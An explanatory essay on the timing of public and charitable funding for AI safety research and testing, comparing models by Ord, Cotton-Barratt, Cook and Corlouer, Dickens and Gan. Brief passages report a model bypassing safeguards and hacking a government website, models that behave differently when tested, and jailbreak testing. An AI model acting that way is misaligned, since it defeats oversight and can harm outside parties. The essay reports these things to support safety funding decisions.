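# When to fund AI safety research and testing if current risk seems low

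## The question of timing and the terms it needs

AI safety research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend and on preventing their misuse. Governments and charitable foundations fund part of it. Governments also fund testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025) measure what new AI systems can do. These funders have to decide when to spend, because research and testing cost money as soon as they start, while serious harm from AI may be years away or may never happen.

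A finance ministry can pay this year for a hundred researchers and testers whose work may matter only in the 2030s, or it can put the money into hospitals or debt repayment and start hiring once the danger is clear. A foundation's choice is slightly different because its money grows while it waits. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, an essay on a forum for effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence), sets out the trade-off. Spending now makes it more likely that enough research will exist if artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can) arrives soon, while spending later lets investments pay for more research in total. Early measures may turn out not to work and late ones may leave people exposed, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in *International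 AI Safety Report 2026*.

### Three claims about early spending

People who favour early spending often combine the claims that it is cheaper, that it works better and that waiting would be imprudent. Any one of these can be true even if the others are false, and each needs different evidence.

The cost claim is that a unit of work, such as a year of a trained researcher's time or one finished test, costs less if done early. The claim usually rests on adjustment cost, the extra cost of expanding quickly, which comes from higher wages, weaker projects and time lost in retraining. The claim is stronger if research fields that grew fast paid noticeably more per unit than fields that grew slowly. It fails if they did not, or if the price of the work falls over time, as it might once AI systems do part of the research.

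The comparison also has to include what the money earns if it is invested until it is spent. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) assumes a real return of a few percent a year, enough to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Suppose a researcher-year costs £100,000 today and £120,000, after inflation, in ten years. At a real 3% a year, £100,000 grows to about £134,000, so waiting still buys more research time even though the price has risen.

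The effectiveness claim is that a unit of work does more good early, regardless of its cost. Testing it requires holding the date of the danger fixed and comparing, for example, how much a researcher-year in 2027 and one in 2034 would each reduce a danger that comes in 2036. Ord gives arguments on both sides. The argument against early work is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to make out its form, so early researchers may pick the wrong problem, or one that mainstream AI research would have solved anyway. The argument for early work is serial depth. Some research runs in stages that each depend on the one before, so late funding cannot pay for all of them to be done at once. Diminishing returns also favour early work, because each extra pound spent in the same period buys less progress than the one before, and a crash programme concentrates its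 spending in one period.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that early work on growth or on choosing a direction could be worth ten times as much. These were guesses, made while looking 25 to 35 years ahead. Over five years, nearsightedness should reduce the value of early research much less. Tracing current safety methods back to their origins would give better evidence. The effectiveness claim would be stronger if later researchers relied on early results they could not have reproduced quickly, and weaker if nobody used the early results.

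The good done per pound is the good done per unit of work divided by the cost per unit. Work that costs half as much but is a tenth as effective does a fifth as much good per pound. We can therefore conclude very little about the value of funding early researchers from the fact that they are cheap, unless we also know how effective their work is.

The insurance claim is that early work is worth funding even if it is neither cheaper nor more effective than later work, because the danger may arrive before the later work is done. In that case, the later work would be worth nothing. The early work must still do some good for this claim to hold. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) bases his case for early work largely on uncertainty about when risks will arrive. Only people alive and working today can address the early risks, while many more will have the chance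 to work on late ones. Because fewer people will have worked on the early risks, an extra unit of effort on them does more good. He averages over the possible dates, so his measure of "good per unit" includes part of the insurance value. Holding the date fixed for the effectiveness claim keeps the two separate.

The insurance claim holds only if serious danger has a real chance of coming soon, building the capacity to meet it takes longer than the warning lasts, and that capacity prevents more expected harm than it costs. If a hazard reliably came with five years' warning and a ministry could assemble a team to meet it in one, the claim would fail for that hazard.

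An uneventful decade would not refute the claim that early safety work is worth funding as insurance. Cotton-Barratt considers a 1% chance that advanced AI comes soon. In most of the other 99 cases, he notes, people looking back will think the chance was far below 1%, perhaps effectively zero, and the preparation will look like a waste even if it was sound insurance. But the claim is also easy to abuse, because no uneventful year ever counts against it. Anyone who relies on it should state a probability in advance, so that others can check such forecasts across many hazards.

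### Current, future and perceived risk

Current risk is the chance of serious harm from existing AI systems, and future risk is the chance of such harm from systems that do not exist yet. Perceived risk is how dangerous officials, donors, experts or the public believe AI to be, and it may differ from either.

Hacking shows how much future risk can differ from current risk. According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks 9% of the time in late 2023 and 50% of the time two years later. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for people with more than ten years' experience. In 2026 it reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model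 has to break into step by step. An official who looked only at the models of late 2023 would have correctly found little to fear from them.

The example uses a test score, which measures ability rather than harm, and it benefits from hindsight, since hacking ability did rise. It still shows why only future risk can make preparation valuable. A team that starts work today and delivers in two years cannot prevent the harm that today's systems cause in the meantime. That harm calls for a response such as patching the software or withdrawing the product. If future risk is low, preparation can prevent little, however high current risk is.

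Current risk then matters to the decision mainly as evidence about future risk, and how good that evidence is depends on the hazard. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* contrasts asteroids, whose risk is spread roughly evenly over time, with climate change, whose effects are likely to be moderate in the near term and potentially large later. This decade's risk is a fair guide to the next decade's for asteroids but, judging by the hacking scores, a poor one for AI.

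A claim that current risk is low needs to specify which danger it means, because the risk is not low for all of them. AI-generated sexual abuse material and AI-assisted cyberattacks already do harm. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio, Clare and their co-writers judged in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, still described capabilities as insufficient in July. In September, it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding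 to guard against AI risks*. That incident fell well short of a lasting loss of control.

Finance ministries already know a case in which perceived and actual risk move in opposite directions. Claudio Borio of the Bank for International Settlements, the bank for central banks, used the term "paradox of financial instability" to describe how the financial system looks strongest when it is most vulnerable, because apparent low risk is a sign of aggressive risk-taking. Central Banking's *BIS's Borio on the paradox of financial instability* reports his speech.

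Estimates of AI risk can be too high or too low. Good test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice, which inflates perceived risk. But the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a system can do, and some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The Singapore agenda reports that the testing firm Apollo Research concluded, for this reason, that its evaluations of Claude 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of how well the model's aims matched its developer's.

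### What the money buys

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) sorts safety research into four areas. Risk assessment means estimating how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers methods for building systems that do what their designers specify, and for checking that they do. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves. Societal resilience means preparing for failures that the other measures don't prevent, for example by repairing software flaws faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

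The narrower term "evaluation capacity" means the staff, test suites, computing power and access to models that an organization needs to measure what AI systems can do and how they behave. A ministry can fund these separately, and there is no reason to expect the best time to be the same for all of them.

A trained team is probably the best thing to fund early. Ord includes training among the things to do early because a skill gained sooner is in use for longer. He also argues that flexible resources are least affected by the difficulty of foreseeing what will be needed. Some staff could switch fields, for example, if the danger turned out to be biological rather than digital. A team's workload can also jump. When AISI staff looked for universal jailbreaks (techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request), they needed about 40 times as much expert effort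 for one model as for another released six months earlier. This comparison covers only two models and one field, biological misuse, but an organisation that had sized its team for the earlier model would have been short of staff. Funding a team early does, however, mean paying salaries every year, whether or not the danger comes.

Test suites become outdated faster. Developers and researchers keep introducing benchmarks, which are standardised tests of AI systems, and the Singapore contributors describe how models then saturate them, meaning that the best systems all score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them. A suite that a ministry buys in 2026 for use in 2032 may measure nothing useful by then. But seeing a trend requires early results, and the rise from 9% to 50% is visible only because AISI had results from late 2023 to compare with. So it makes sense to buy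 some tests early for the baseline and to budget for replacing them.

Funders can usually wait to buy computing power, because a cluster bought years ahead would mostly sit idle and lose value as faster chips appear. Cloud companies rent machines by the hour, and developers sometimes supply computing and model access together. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are providing up to £200 million of model credits for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Buying early may make sense if there is reason to fear a shortage when the computing power is needed.

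Funding alone does not secure access to models. Outside testers want to examine a system closely, while its developer wants to protect trade secrets. One solution under study is a double-blind arrangement, in which the testers never see the model's internal parameters and the developer never learns exactly which tests they ran. Engineers still have to build much of this, and the two sides have to agree on how much access each kind of test requires. Both tasks depend more on time than on money, which favours an early start.

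Research results are the hardest to time. Nearsightedness affects them most, because a finding about one type of AI system may not apply to its successor, but serial depth favours an early start on any work that needs many steps. Ord also allows for early research that is mainly useful indirectly, because it can show whether a risk is credible or give the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers. A funder who wants these benefits should judge the project by whether it provides them, even if the finding itself goes out of date.

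### Counter-cyclical, pro-cyclical and precautionary spending

Economists apply the first two words to the business cycle. *Countercyclical Policy* (2005), an entry in the US Government Accountability Office's glossary, defines the term as policy that aims to reduce the size and duration of swings in economic activity. As the World Bank's *Understanding Macroeconomic Volatility* points out, this means restraint in good times as well as higher spending in hard times. People often overlook the restraint, and governments find it difficult.

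In AI safety funding, the cycle is the rise and fall of alarm. Counter-cyclical spending is spending that a government or donor builds up or holds steady while perceived risk is low, so that capacity exists when risk rises. The parallel with economics is loose, since this definition doesn't require cuts when alarm peaks. Pro-cyclical spending rises after alarming events and falls or stagnates when attention fades. In public health this pattern is called "panic and neglect", as in the title of the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness' *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*. The World Economic Forum's *COVID-19* (2021) describes how calls to prepare for the next pandemic lead to action, but attention then shifts to new crises.

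Precautionary spending is spending to reduce a possible harm before there is firm evidence of its size or likelihood. The term describes a funder's reason for spending, which can apply in any year, whether concern about the risk is high or low. Identifying that reason requires the business case, the minister's statement or the grant memo. "Counter-cyclical" and "pro-cyclical" describe a pattern over time, which a single grant cannot show. Identifying the pattern requires several years of budgets and some measure of perceived risk.

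Spending can therefore be pro-cyclical even when the reason for it is precautionary. The reason given for Britain's extra £120 million for AISI in October 2026 was to stay at the forefront of understanding AI's capabilities and risks, but the funding followed months of security incidents, so its timing looks pro-cyclical. Spending can also be counter-cyclical without being precautionary. A ministry might hold its testing budget level through ten quiet years because it hopes to attract AI companies, or because nobody reopened a long-term settlement, and the capacity would still be there when risk rose.

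## Mathematical models of when to spend

Several people have tried to calculate when money or labour for AI safety does the most good. Their models range from a ratio of a few terms to a system of equations with about 40 inputs. Nobody has measured most of those inputs, so the answers matter less than the assumptions behind them and how much an assumption would have to change to reverse the answer.

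### Ord's five effects

In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord lists five ways the timing of a piece of work changes its value. The essay has no equations, but later models express much of it mathematically.

Nearsightedness is the only factor that favours late work. Early researchers may pick the wrong problem, or struggle with a job that later tools would make easy.

The other four favour early work. Course setting means checking whether effort is going in the right direction and redirecting it if not. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training generalists. The sooner it notices the mistake, the fewer years it wastes. Self-improvement means making a person or organisation more capable in a way that lasts with little upkeep. Examples include earning a degree and making an organisation less likely to collapse.

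Growth is work that produces more labour or money later. Ord thought an hour spent early on recruiting could well lead to a hundred extra hours of work. But recruitment levels off once the most interested people have joined, and a movement that expands too fast may lose its original values or fall apart. The last effect is serial depth, the need to finish one stage of research before starting the next. Ord was least sure about this effect, but the business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most. Serial depth is therefore a weak reason to begin 30 years early, but a fairly strong reason to begin now if the danger is five years away.

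Ord concluded that recruiting, training and choosing a direction should come first, and research on specific dangers later. This advice depends heavily on his time horizon. A field that grows 10% a year is 17 times larger after 30 years but only a third larger after three, so a short horizon removes most of the reason for putting recruitment ahead of research.

### Cotton-Barratt's comparison of early and late arrival

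Ord treated the date of the danger as roughly known, while Cotton-Barratt considered the case where it is uncertain. He split the future into two scenarios: S, in which roughly human-level AI arrives by 2035, and L, in which it arrives between 2035 and 2085. He then compared one extra unit of work aimed at S with one aimed at L.

The value v of a unit of work is the probability p of facing the problem, multiplied by the chance m that the extra unit solves it. To estimate m, Cotton-Barratt assumed that nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is. In that case, he argued, the chance of success should rise with the logarithm of the total work done, so that going from 10 to 100 researcher-years helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The slope of a logarithm at r is 1/r. One more unit on top of a total of r therefore adds a chance proportional to 1/r. Work done today may also miss the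 target, so he multiplied by n, the relevance of present work to the problem. That makes m proportional to n/r, and dividing the value for S by the value for L gives:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The last ratio is upside down because a unit of work matters less when other people do more.

Cotton-Barratt collected guesses for each ratio from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. The median guesses were that S was 0.22 times as likely as L, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to S as to L, and that L would receive 10 times as much work in total. Their product is 3.3, so on these guesses a unit of work aimed at early arrival does about three times as much good as one aimed at later arrival.

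This direct model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt also built a growth model with the opposite assumption, in which work attracts more work. If someone raises the total done so far by 1%, the total stays 1% higher until the solution is due. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% adds the same chance of success whatever the date. All that matters then is how large a percentage one unit adds, which depends on h, the amount of work already done:

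v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

Now the work aimed at late arrival is worth about one and a half times as much. The models give different results because they make different assumptions about how today's unit of work fares as the field expands. In the direct model, later researchers' work dilutes its contribution, and does so ten times as much in L. In the growth model, the unit grows along with the field and keeps its share, so the factor of ten does not apply. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two. A funder choosing between them has to judge whether a grant brings in researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

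The guesses behind the medians varied a great deal:

| Ratio | Individual guesses | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, p(S)/p(L) | eight guesses, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Past work, h(L)/h(S) | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Changing one guess can reverse either result. If L gets only 1.4 times as much work as S, the direct model gives 0.46 instead of 3.3. If past work on L is 6.5 times past work on S, the growth model gives 1.4 instead of 0.66. Using the lowest guess for every ratio and then the highest gives a range of 0.12 to 153 in the direct model, although these extremes mix answers from different people.

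Cotton-Barratt also warned that the result depended heavily on the logarithm. If the chance of success rose in proportion to total work, with no diminishing returns, the factor of ten would become one and the direct model would give 0.33, which favours late arrival. If the chance rose with total work to the power 0.3, the factor would be about 5 and the result 1.65. The model therefore favours early arrival when diminishing returns are fairly strong, whatever their exact form, but not when they are weak.

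The likelihood guesses are eleven years old. A funder who now considers S as likely as L, and keeps the other medians unchanged, gets 15 from the direct model and 3 from the growth model. Both models favor S if it is at least a third as likely as L. But the other medians should change too, because fewer years remain before 2035 and the field has done more work since 2015.

### Cook and Corlouer's spending schedule

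Cotton-Barratt's ratio helps a funder choose which scenario to prepare for, but not decide how much of an endowment to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to calculate that amount. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money committed to AI risk and splits spending between research and influence, meaning control over how companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) through personal contacts or law.

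The model follows three stocks: money M, research R and influence I. Let x be the yearly spending on research and y the yearly spending on influence. With Cook's central guesses filled in, the equations are:

dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c(t) × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

In the money equation, unspent funds grow at the rate r. Cook counted money from new donors as well as investment returns, so he set r at 20% a year in 2022, falling to 8.5% over the following decade.

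The exponent 0.3 in the research equation represents diminishing returns. Doubling the spending in a given year multiplies that year's new research by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. Returns would not diminish if the exponent were 1, and extra spending would add almost no research if it were near zero. The term 0.03R is depreciation, meaning that existing research loses its usefulness at a continuous rate of 3% a year. If spending stopped, a share e^(−0.03t) of the research would still be useful after t years, which falls to half after about 23 years.

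Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of 2.8 years. The factor c(t) lowers the influence that a dollar buys as more groups compete for the attention of AI developers. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60% as much influence in 2022 as in 2015, and that it would eventually buy only 2% as much. The I^0.3 term has the opposite effect, because people who already have influence find it easier to gain more.

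Cook and Corlouer combine R and I into a single measure of preparedness, here called Z, in which research can only partly make up for missing influence and vice versa. If AGI arrives in year t, the chance that it goes well is:

Q(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−l(Z − Z₀)))

Plotted against Z, this is an S-shaped curve. Extra preparedness does little when the funder is hopelessly unprepared, a great deal around the midpoint Z₀, and little again once success is nearly assured. The constant l sets how steep the middle is. The funder doesn't know the arrival date, so the quantity to maximise is an average over all dates, weighted by their probability p(t):

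U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt

The integral runs from the present onwards. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, accounts for the chance that another catastrophe would make the work pointless.

Cook and Corlouer solved this for nine cases, combining median arrival in 2030, 2040 or 2050 with an easy, medium or hard safety problem. The best average spending rate for the rest of the 2020s ranged from about 5% of capital a year, with late arrival and a hard problem, to about 35%, with early arrival and a hard problem. In the middle case, it was about 12%. They estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement were then spending at most 3%.

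At the low end of that range, a funder who spends 5% a year would still end each year richer if money does grow at between 8.5% and 20%. The benefit of following the best schedule also varied a lot. Compared with spending 4% every year, it raised U by 39% when arrival was early and the problem was of medium difficulty, but by less than 2% when arrival was late and the problem was hard.

In one variant, a "fire alarm" tells the funder that AGI is close. If the funder can then spend 10% of the remaining money over six months, U rises by 36% compared with no alarm. With a year's notice and 20% of the money, it rises by 56%. Adding the alarm also raises the best spending rate for the period before it. A likely reason is that Cook assumed last-minute money buys little by itself, and that the few researchers able to use it get more done if they have a larger stock of earlier research to build on.

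The exact percentages are less trustworthy than that reasoning. Cook represented worse returns to research after the alarm by lowering the exponent on spending from 0.3 to 0.05, but the effect of this change depends on the unit of money. If spending of $800 million a year is measured in millions, 800^0.3 is 7.4 and 800^0.05 is 1.4, so returns get worse. If it is measured in billions, the same sum is 0.8, and the lower exponent gives the larger result. Cook used millions, so returns change in the intended direction, but the size of the change is still determined by an arbitrary choice of unit. The main 5% to 35% results assume no alarm and avoid this problem.

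Cook and Corlouer acknowledged that their inputs were weak. Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more", and that Corlouer did not necessarily endorse the estimates. They thought the model's biggest flaw was that research grows only when this one funder pays for it. If universities or AI companies would solve much of the problem anyway, the funder's timing matters far less. They also held returns constant over time, ignored any effect of spending on when AGI arrives, and could not guarantee that their software had always found the best schedule.

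In November 2022 Cook added a version in which nearly every input varies at random across a range, to find a spending rate that does well in many possible worlds. The best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook had run few samples and called the results preliminary. The results still support spending more than donors did in 2022, but by a much smaller margin than the 35% case does.

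None of these rates should guide a budget in 2026. Cook's starting sum of $4 billion was a share of the movement's wealth, which he put at $32.3 billion in October 2022. More than half of that belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The loss affects the schedule as well as the total, because in the model a poorer funder should spend a smaller fraction each year and save towards the steep part of the S-curve, while a richer one can aim for it immediately.

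### Dickens's case for saving

Michael Dickens's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021) reached much lower rates with a simpler model. In the model, a donor starts with a fixed sum and decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and how much to invest. The donor doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed to make it safe. If too little research has been done when AGI arrives, everyone dies; otherwise, the donor can spend any remaining money on other good things.

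When arrival is very unlikely in the current decade, the best choice is to spend nothing and invest everything. With a median arrival date 100 years away, spending stays at zero for 50 years and then runs at about 1% of capital a year. With a median of around 2050, spending peaks at 3% a year. Even with a median ten years away, the donor spends 5% a year in the first decade and 1% to 2% afterwards.

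Two assumptions explain most of the difference between this 5% and Cook and Corlouer's 35%. First, leftover money has value in Dickens's model but not in theirs. When Dickens left that value out in an earlier draft, the best spending rates were much higher, in some conditions reaching 100% of the budget at once. Second, Dickens assumes that money can be turned into research instantly and at any scale. If a donor can buy a century's research in one decade at no extra cost, the only downside of waiting is that AGI might come first.

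The value of leftover money is debatable. In a later forum comment, Cook guessed that capital would most likely be useless after superintelligence, which favours giving more aggressively. A finance ministry's situation is different because it can use money it doesn't spend on AI safety to fund schools or pay down debt now.

In the models Dickens built for *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (2020), the better option depended on the assumptions. Giving later looked better in the simplest model, where the movement doesn't grow and nobody else spends anything. Faster growth or more outside spending favoured giving now, because a donor's money counts for more before others start paying. This is close to the reasoning in Cotton-Barratt's direct model.

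Dickens's newest model, in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), is for his own savings. He wants to give an equal amount every year until the "singularity", the point after which his money stops mattering. He would give 20% of his starting wealth each year if he knew that point was five years away, or 10% if he knew it was ten. With even odds between the two, he splits the money in half and applies one rule to each half, so he gives 15% a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five. Using a full spread of dates with a median of seven years, he would give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that.

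Dickens used a shorter median than the 2021 model, left out investment returns, and assumed level giving, whereas the 2021 model calculated the best pattern of giving. The rise from 5% to 20% is therefore not evidence that he found a flaw in the earlier model.

### A worked example

A small example using Cook and Corlouer's research equation shows how diminishing returns, depreciation and an uncertain date interact. With no starting stock, spending x a year adds x^0.3 units of research a year. Two plans each spend 10 units of money over a decade. Plan A spends 1 unit a year for ten years. Plan B spends nothing for eight years and then 5 units a year for two.

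Plan A adds 1 unit of research a year, because 1^0.3 is 1. Plan B adds 5^0.3, or about 1.62, while it is running. It spends five times as much in those years and gets 62% more research. If a plan adds g units a year for T years and research depreciates at the rate δ, the stock at the end is:

g × (1 − e^(−δT))/δ

The example uses two depreciation rates. Cook guessed 3% for research in general and, in an alternative model, 50% for work that helps immediately but dates quickly, such as fitting safety measures to the AI systems of the day. Both rates are continuous, so at 50%, about 39% of the stock is lost each year.

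| Depreciation and arrival date | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, risk arrives at the end of year ten | 8.64 | 3.15 |
| 50%, risk arrives at the end of year ten | 1.99 | 2.05 |
| 3%, risk arrives at the end of year five | 4.64 | 0 |
| 50%, risk arrives at the end of year five | 1.84 | 0 |

At 3% depreciation, Plan A ends with almost three times as much useful research as Plan B for the same money. At 50%, Plan B ends slightly ahead. Less than 1% of Plan A's first-year work is still useful at the end of the decade, and its stock can never exceed 2 however long it continues, whereas Plan B's stock passes 2 in two years.

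A and B tie at 50%, but A is better if there is any real doubt about when the risk will arrive. Suppose it arrives at the end of either year five or year ten, and the benefit is proportional to the stock of research. Compared with A, B gains 0.06 if the risk arrives late and loses 1.84 if it arrives early, so a 4% chance of early arrival is enough to make A the better plan. This illustrates the insurance claim, because A protects against early arrival and gives up little if the risk arrives late.

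Interest improves B's position. Suppose the funder receives 1 unit of money a year and, under B, invests it at 5%, compounded continuously. The funder can then spend 6.17 a year in the last two years instead of 5. This is 23% more money, but it buys only 6.5% more research because of diminishing returns. B's stock rises from 3.15 to 3.35 at 3% depreciation, still far behind A, and from 2.05 to 2.18 at 50% depreciation. At 50%, the chance of early arrival needed to justify A rises to about 10%.

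To catch up with A at 3% depreciation, B would have to spend about 145 a year in its last two years, or 29 times A's total budget. Its investments would need to return nearly 80% a year to pay for that. One reader of Dickens's 2026 post suggested that 50% to 100% a year was a reasonable expectation for hedge funds that bet on AI. Dickens, who assumes 5% after inflation, disagreed, pointing out that shares that have done unusually well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards. A donor who agrees with the reader has a serious financial reason to wait, provided the investments can be sold before the danger arrives.

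The exponent 0.3 is the example's only penalty for rushing. Higher wages and time lost to training, where they can be measured, would add to B's penalty. If AI systems take over part of the research, B's late spending would buy more.

### Models of safety research during rapid AI progress

Two papers from 2026 deal with a much shorter period, in which AI systems speed up AI research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger AI, and safety research. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly all intellectual work. Gan took this scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its worked example, the group put the chance of losing control of AI during those months at 75%.

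Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a limit of 12 months on delay. In Gan's model, as in Cook and Corlouer's, safety research protects every later system. Without that protection, the final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes about three months. The full reduction then takes 17 months, and the regulator has 30. The regulator therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research turns out to be less than 57% as productive as Gan's central estimate.

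Under his proposed policy, the company spends some months only on safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts this path a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power to follow it, instead of half, and can use some of the rest to keep producing safety knowledge. One version of this policy cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8% at the lowest productivity that lets the company keep both promises.

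Gan also describes the case for waiting. Later safety research may be more productive, since researchers have stronger systems to study, and its results have less time to go out of date. But waiting leaves the early months unprotected, and a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling. Bostrom (2026) finds more value in late time. In many of his cases, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. However, he models when to deploy, so a funder would still have to decide when to train the people who would use the pause.

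A companion paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), finds that the computing power taken from customers for safety research should be greatest early on, relative to what customers receive, unless the productivity of that research rises fast. This contradicts growth models by Charles Jones and Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which a society moves resources towards safety as it gets richer. Gan gives three reasons for the difference: the regulator in his model values customers' losses equally at every date, the danger ends when the modelled period ends, and learning depends on the share of computing power that goes to safety rather than the amount.

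The last of these is a strong assumption. It means that researchers learn as much in a month from 5% of a small data centre as from 5% of one eight times the size. If the absolute amount of computing power mattered, its rapid growth would be a reason to do more of the work late. Both papers also rely on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements, and Gan describes the numbers as conditional on that scenario.

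### Which conclusions survive changed inputs

Spreading research over time remains the better plan across a wide range of inputs. In the worked example with 3% depreciation, plan A beats plan B until the exponent reaches about 0.93, close to the value of 1 at which returns don't diminish. Cook's range for the exponent was 0.1 to 0.6. At an exponent of 1, plan B wins because its research has had less time to depreciate and spending quickly doesn't make it less productive.

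Depreciation could more easily change which plan wins. The two plans tie at a depreciation rate of about 47% a year with an exponent of 0.3, 20% with 0.6, and about 95% with 0.1. Cook's range for research in general was 1% to 20%, so A wins or ties throughout that range. Work tied to a particular AI system could easily lose value faster, and a funder of such work needs a measured rate before relying on any of these results.

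In every model that varies the arrival date, the best plan in most cases is to spend faster when arrival is likely to be sooner. This agreement is less informative than it may seem, because all of these models assume that money spent after arrival does nothing for safety. Cook and Corlouer found an exception where the best plan can be to save for a late arrival even when an early one is more likely. This can happen if the discount rate is low and the chance of success is very low now but would climb steeply after decades of preparation. The funder then saves for the less likely case because money can't improve the outcome of an early arrival.

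The annual spending percentages are not robust. They range from zero to 35% and change with the value of leftover money, the return on investments and the size of the fund. Some results follow almost directly from the assumptions. Dickens's 2026 schedule is fairly even because he decided to give evenly. Cotton-Barratt's growth model favours work on late-arrival scenarios mainly because he assumed that the benefits of today's work keep compounding until the solution is due, and he said that this pushed the answer in that direction.

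The models' most serious omission is nearsightedness, Ord's main reason for delay, and leaving it out makes waiting look worse. In Cook and Corlouer's central equations, a dollar of research in 2023 buys as much as a dollar in 2035, and the donor in Dickens's 2021 model doesn't get better at choosing projects. Funders in these models learn nothing by waiting, except perhaps that AGI is about to arrive, so the models include no benefit from better forecasts or better-chosen research.

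Suppose, in the worked example, that clearer knowledge of the danger makes all research in the last two years k times as productive under both plans. At 3% depreciation and with arrival in year ten, B overtakes A once k exceeds about 5.6. At Ord's factor of ten, B ends with 31.5 and A with 26.1. B would then be better unless the chance of arrival in year five were above about 54%. But Ord's guess spanned several decades, and a factor of ten within a single decade would need separate evidence.

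## Cost-benefit analysis and the case for waiting

The schedules in the previous section start with money already set aside for AI safety. A finance ministry first has to decide whether to set it aside, normally by cost-benefit analysis, which compares a programme's cost with the value of its effects to the public. A programme can pass this test and still be worth postponing, because the ministry may find out by waiting that it never needed the programme.

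### How the UK government appraises prevention

UK government departments that want significant public money must follow *The Green Book (2026)*, the government's guide to weighing costs, benefits and risks. Officials list several ways to meet an objective, always including carrying on as before. They then estimate the costs of each option and its benefits to UK residents, in pounds where they can. The main benefit of a preventive programme is the expected harm it avoids, calculated by multiplying the size of the harm by the reduction in its probability.

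Officials need to put a price on deaths before they can add them to other costs. Economists work out this price from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. The British examples below use £2 million as a round figure.

Officials also discount later costs and benefits, giving them less weight than earlier ones. The discount rate is 3.5% a year after inflation for the first 30 years, 3% up to year 75 and 2.5% after that. Effects on life and health are discounted at a lower rate of 1.5%, because as people get richer they value an extra pound less but an extra year of life no less.

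The extra £120 million for AISI in October 2026 would break even if it prevented 70 deaths, assuming for simplicity that the government pays it all today and that its only benefit is to prevent deaths in ten years' time. At a 1.5% discount rate, preventing each of those deaths is worth about £1.72 million today. If an AI disaster would kill 70,000 people in Britain, the money would have to lower its probability by 0.1 percentage points to break even, for example from 1% to 0.9%.

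Critics of early spending object that nobody knows such probabilities and that advocates invent them. Officials can partly answer this with the switching value, the point at which a changed assumption makes a programme no longer worth its cost. Here the switching value is a reduction of 0.1 points, so officials only need to judge whether the true reduction is likely to be larger or smaller than that. This doesn't help if they have no idea whether the reduction is 1 point or 0.001, and how well anyone can judge such risks in advance is an empirical question.

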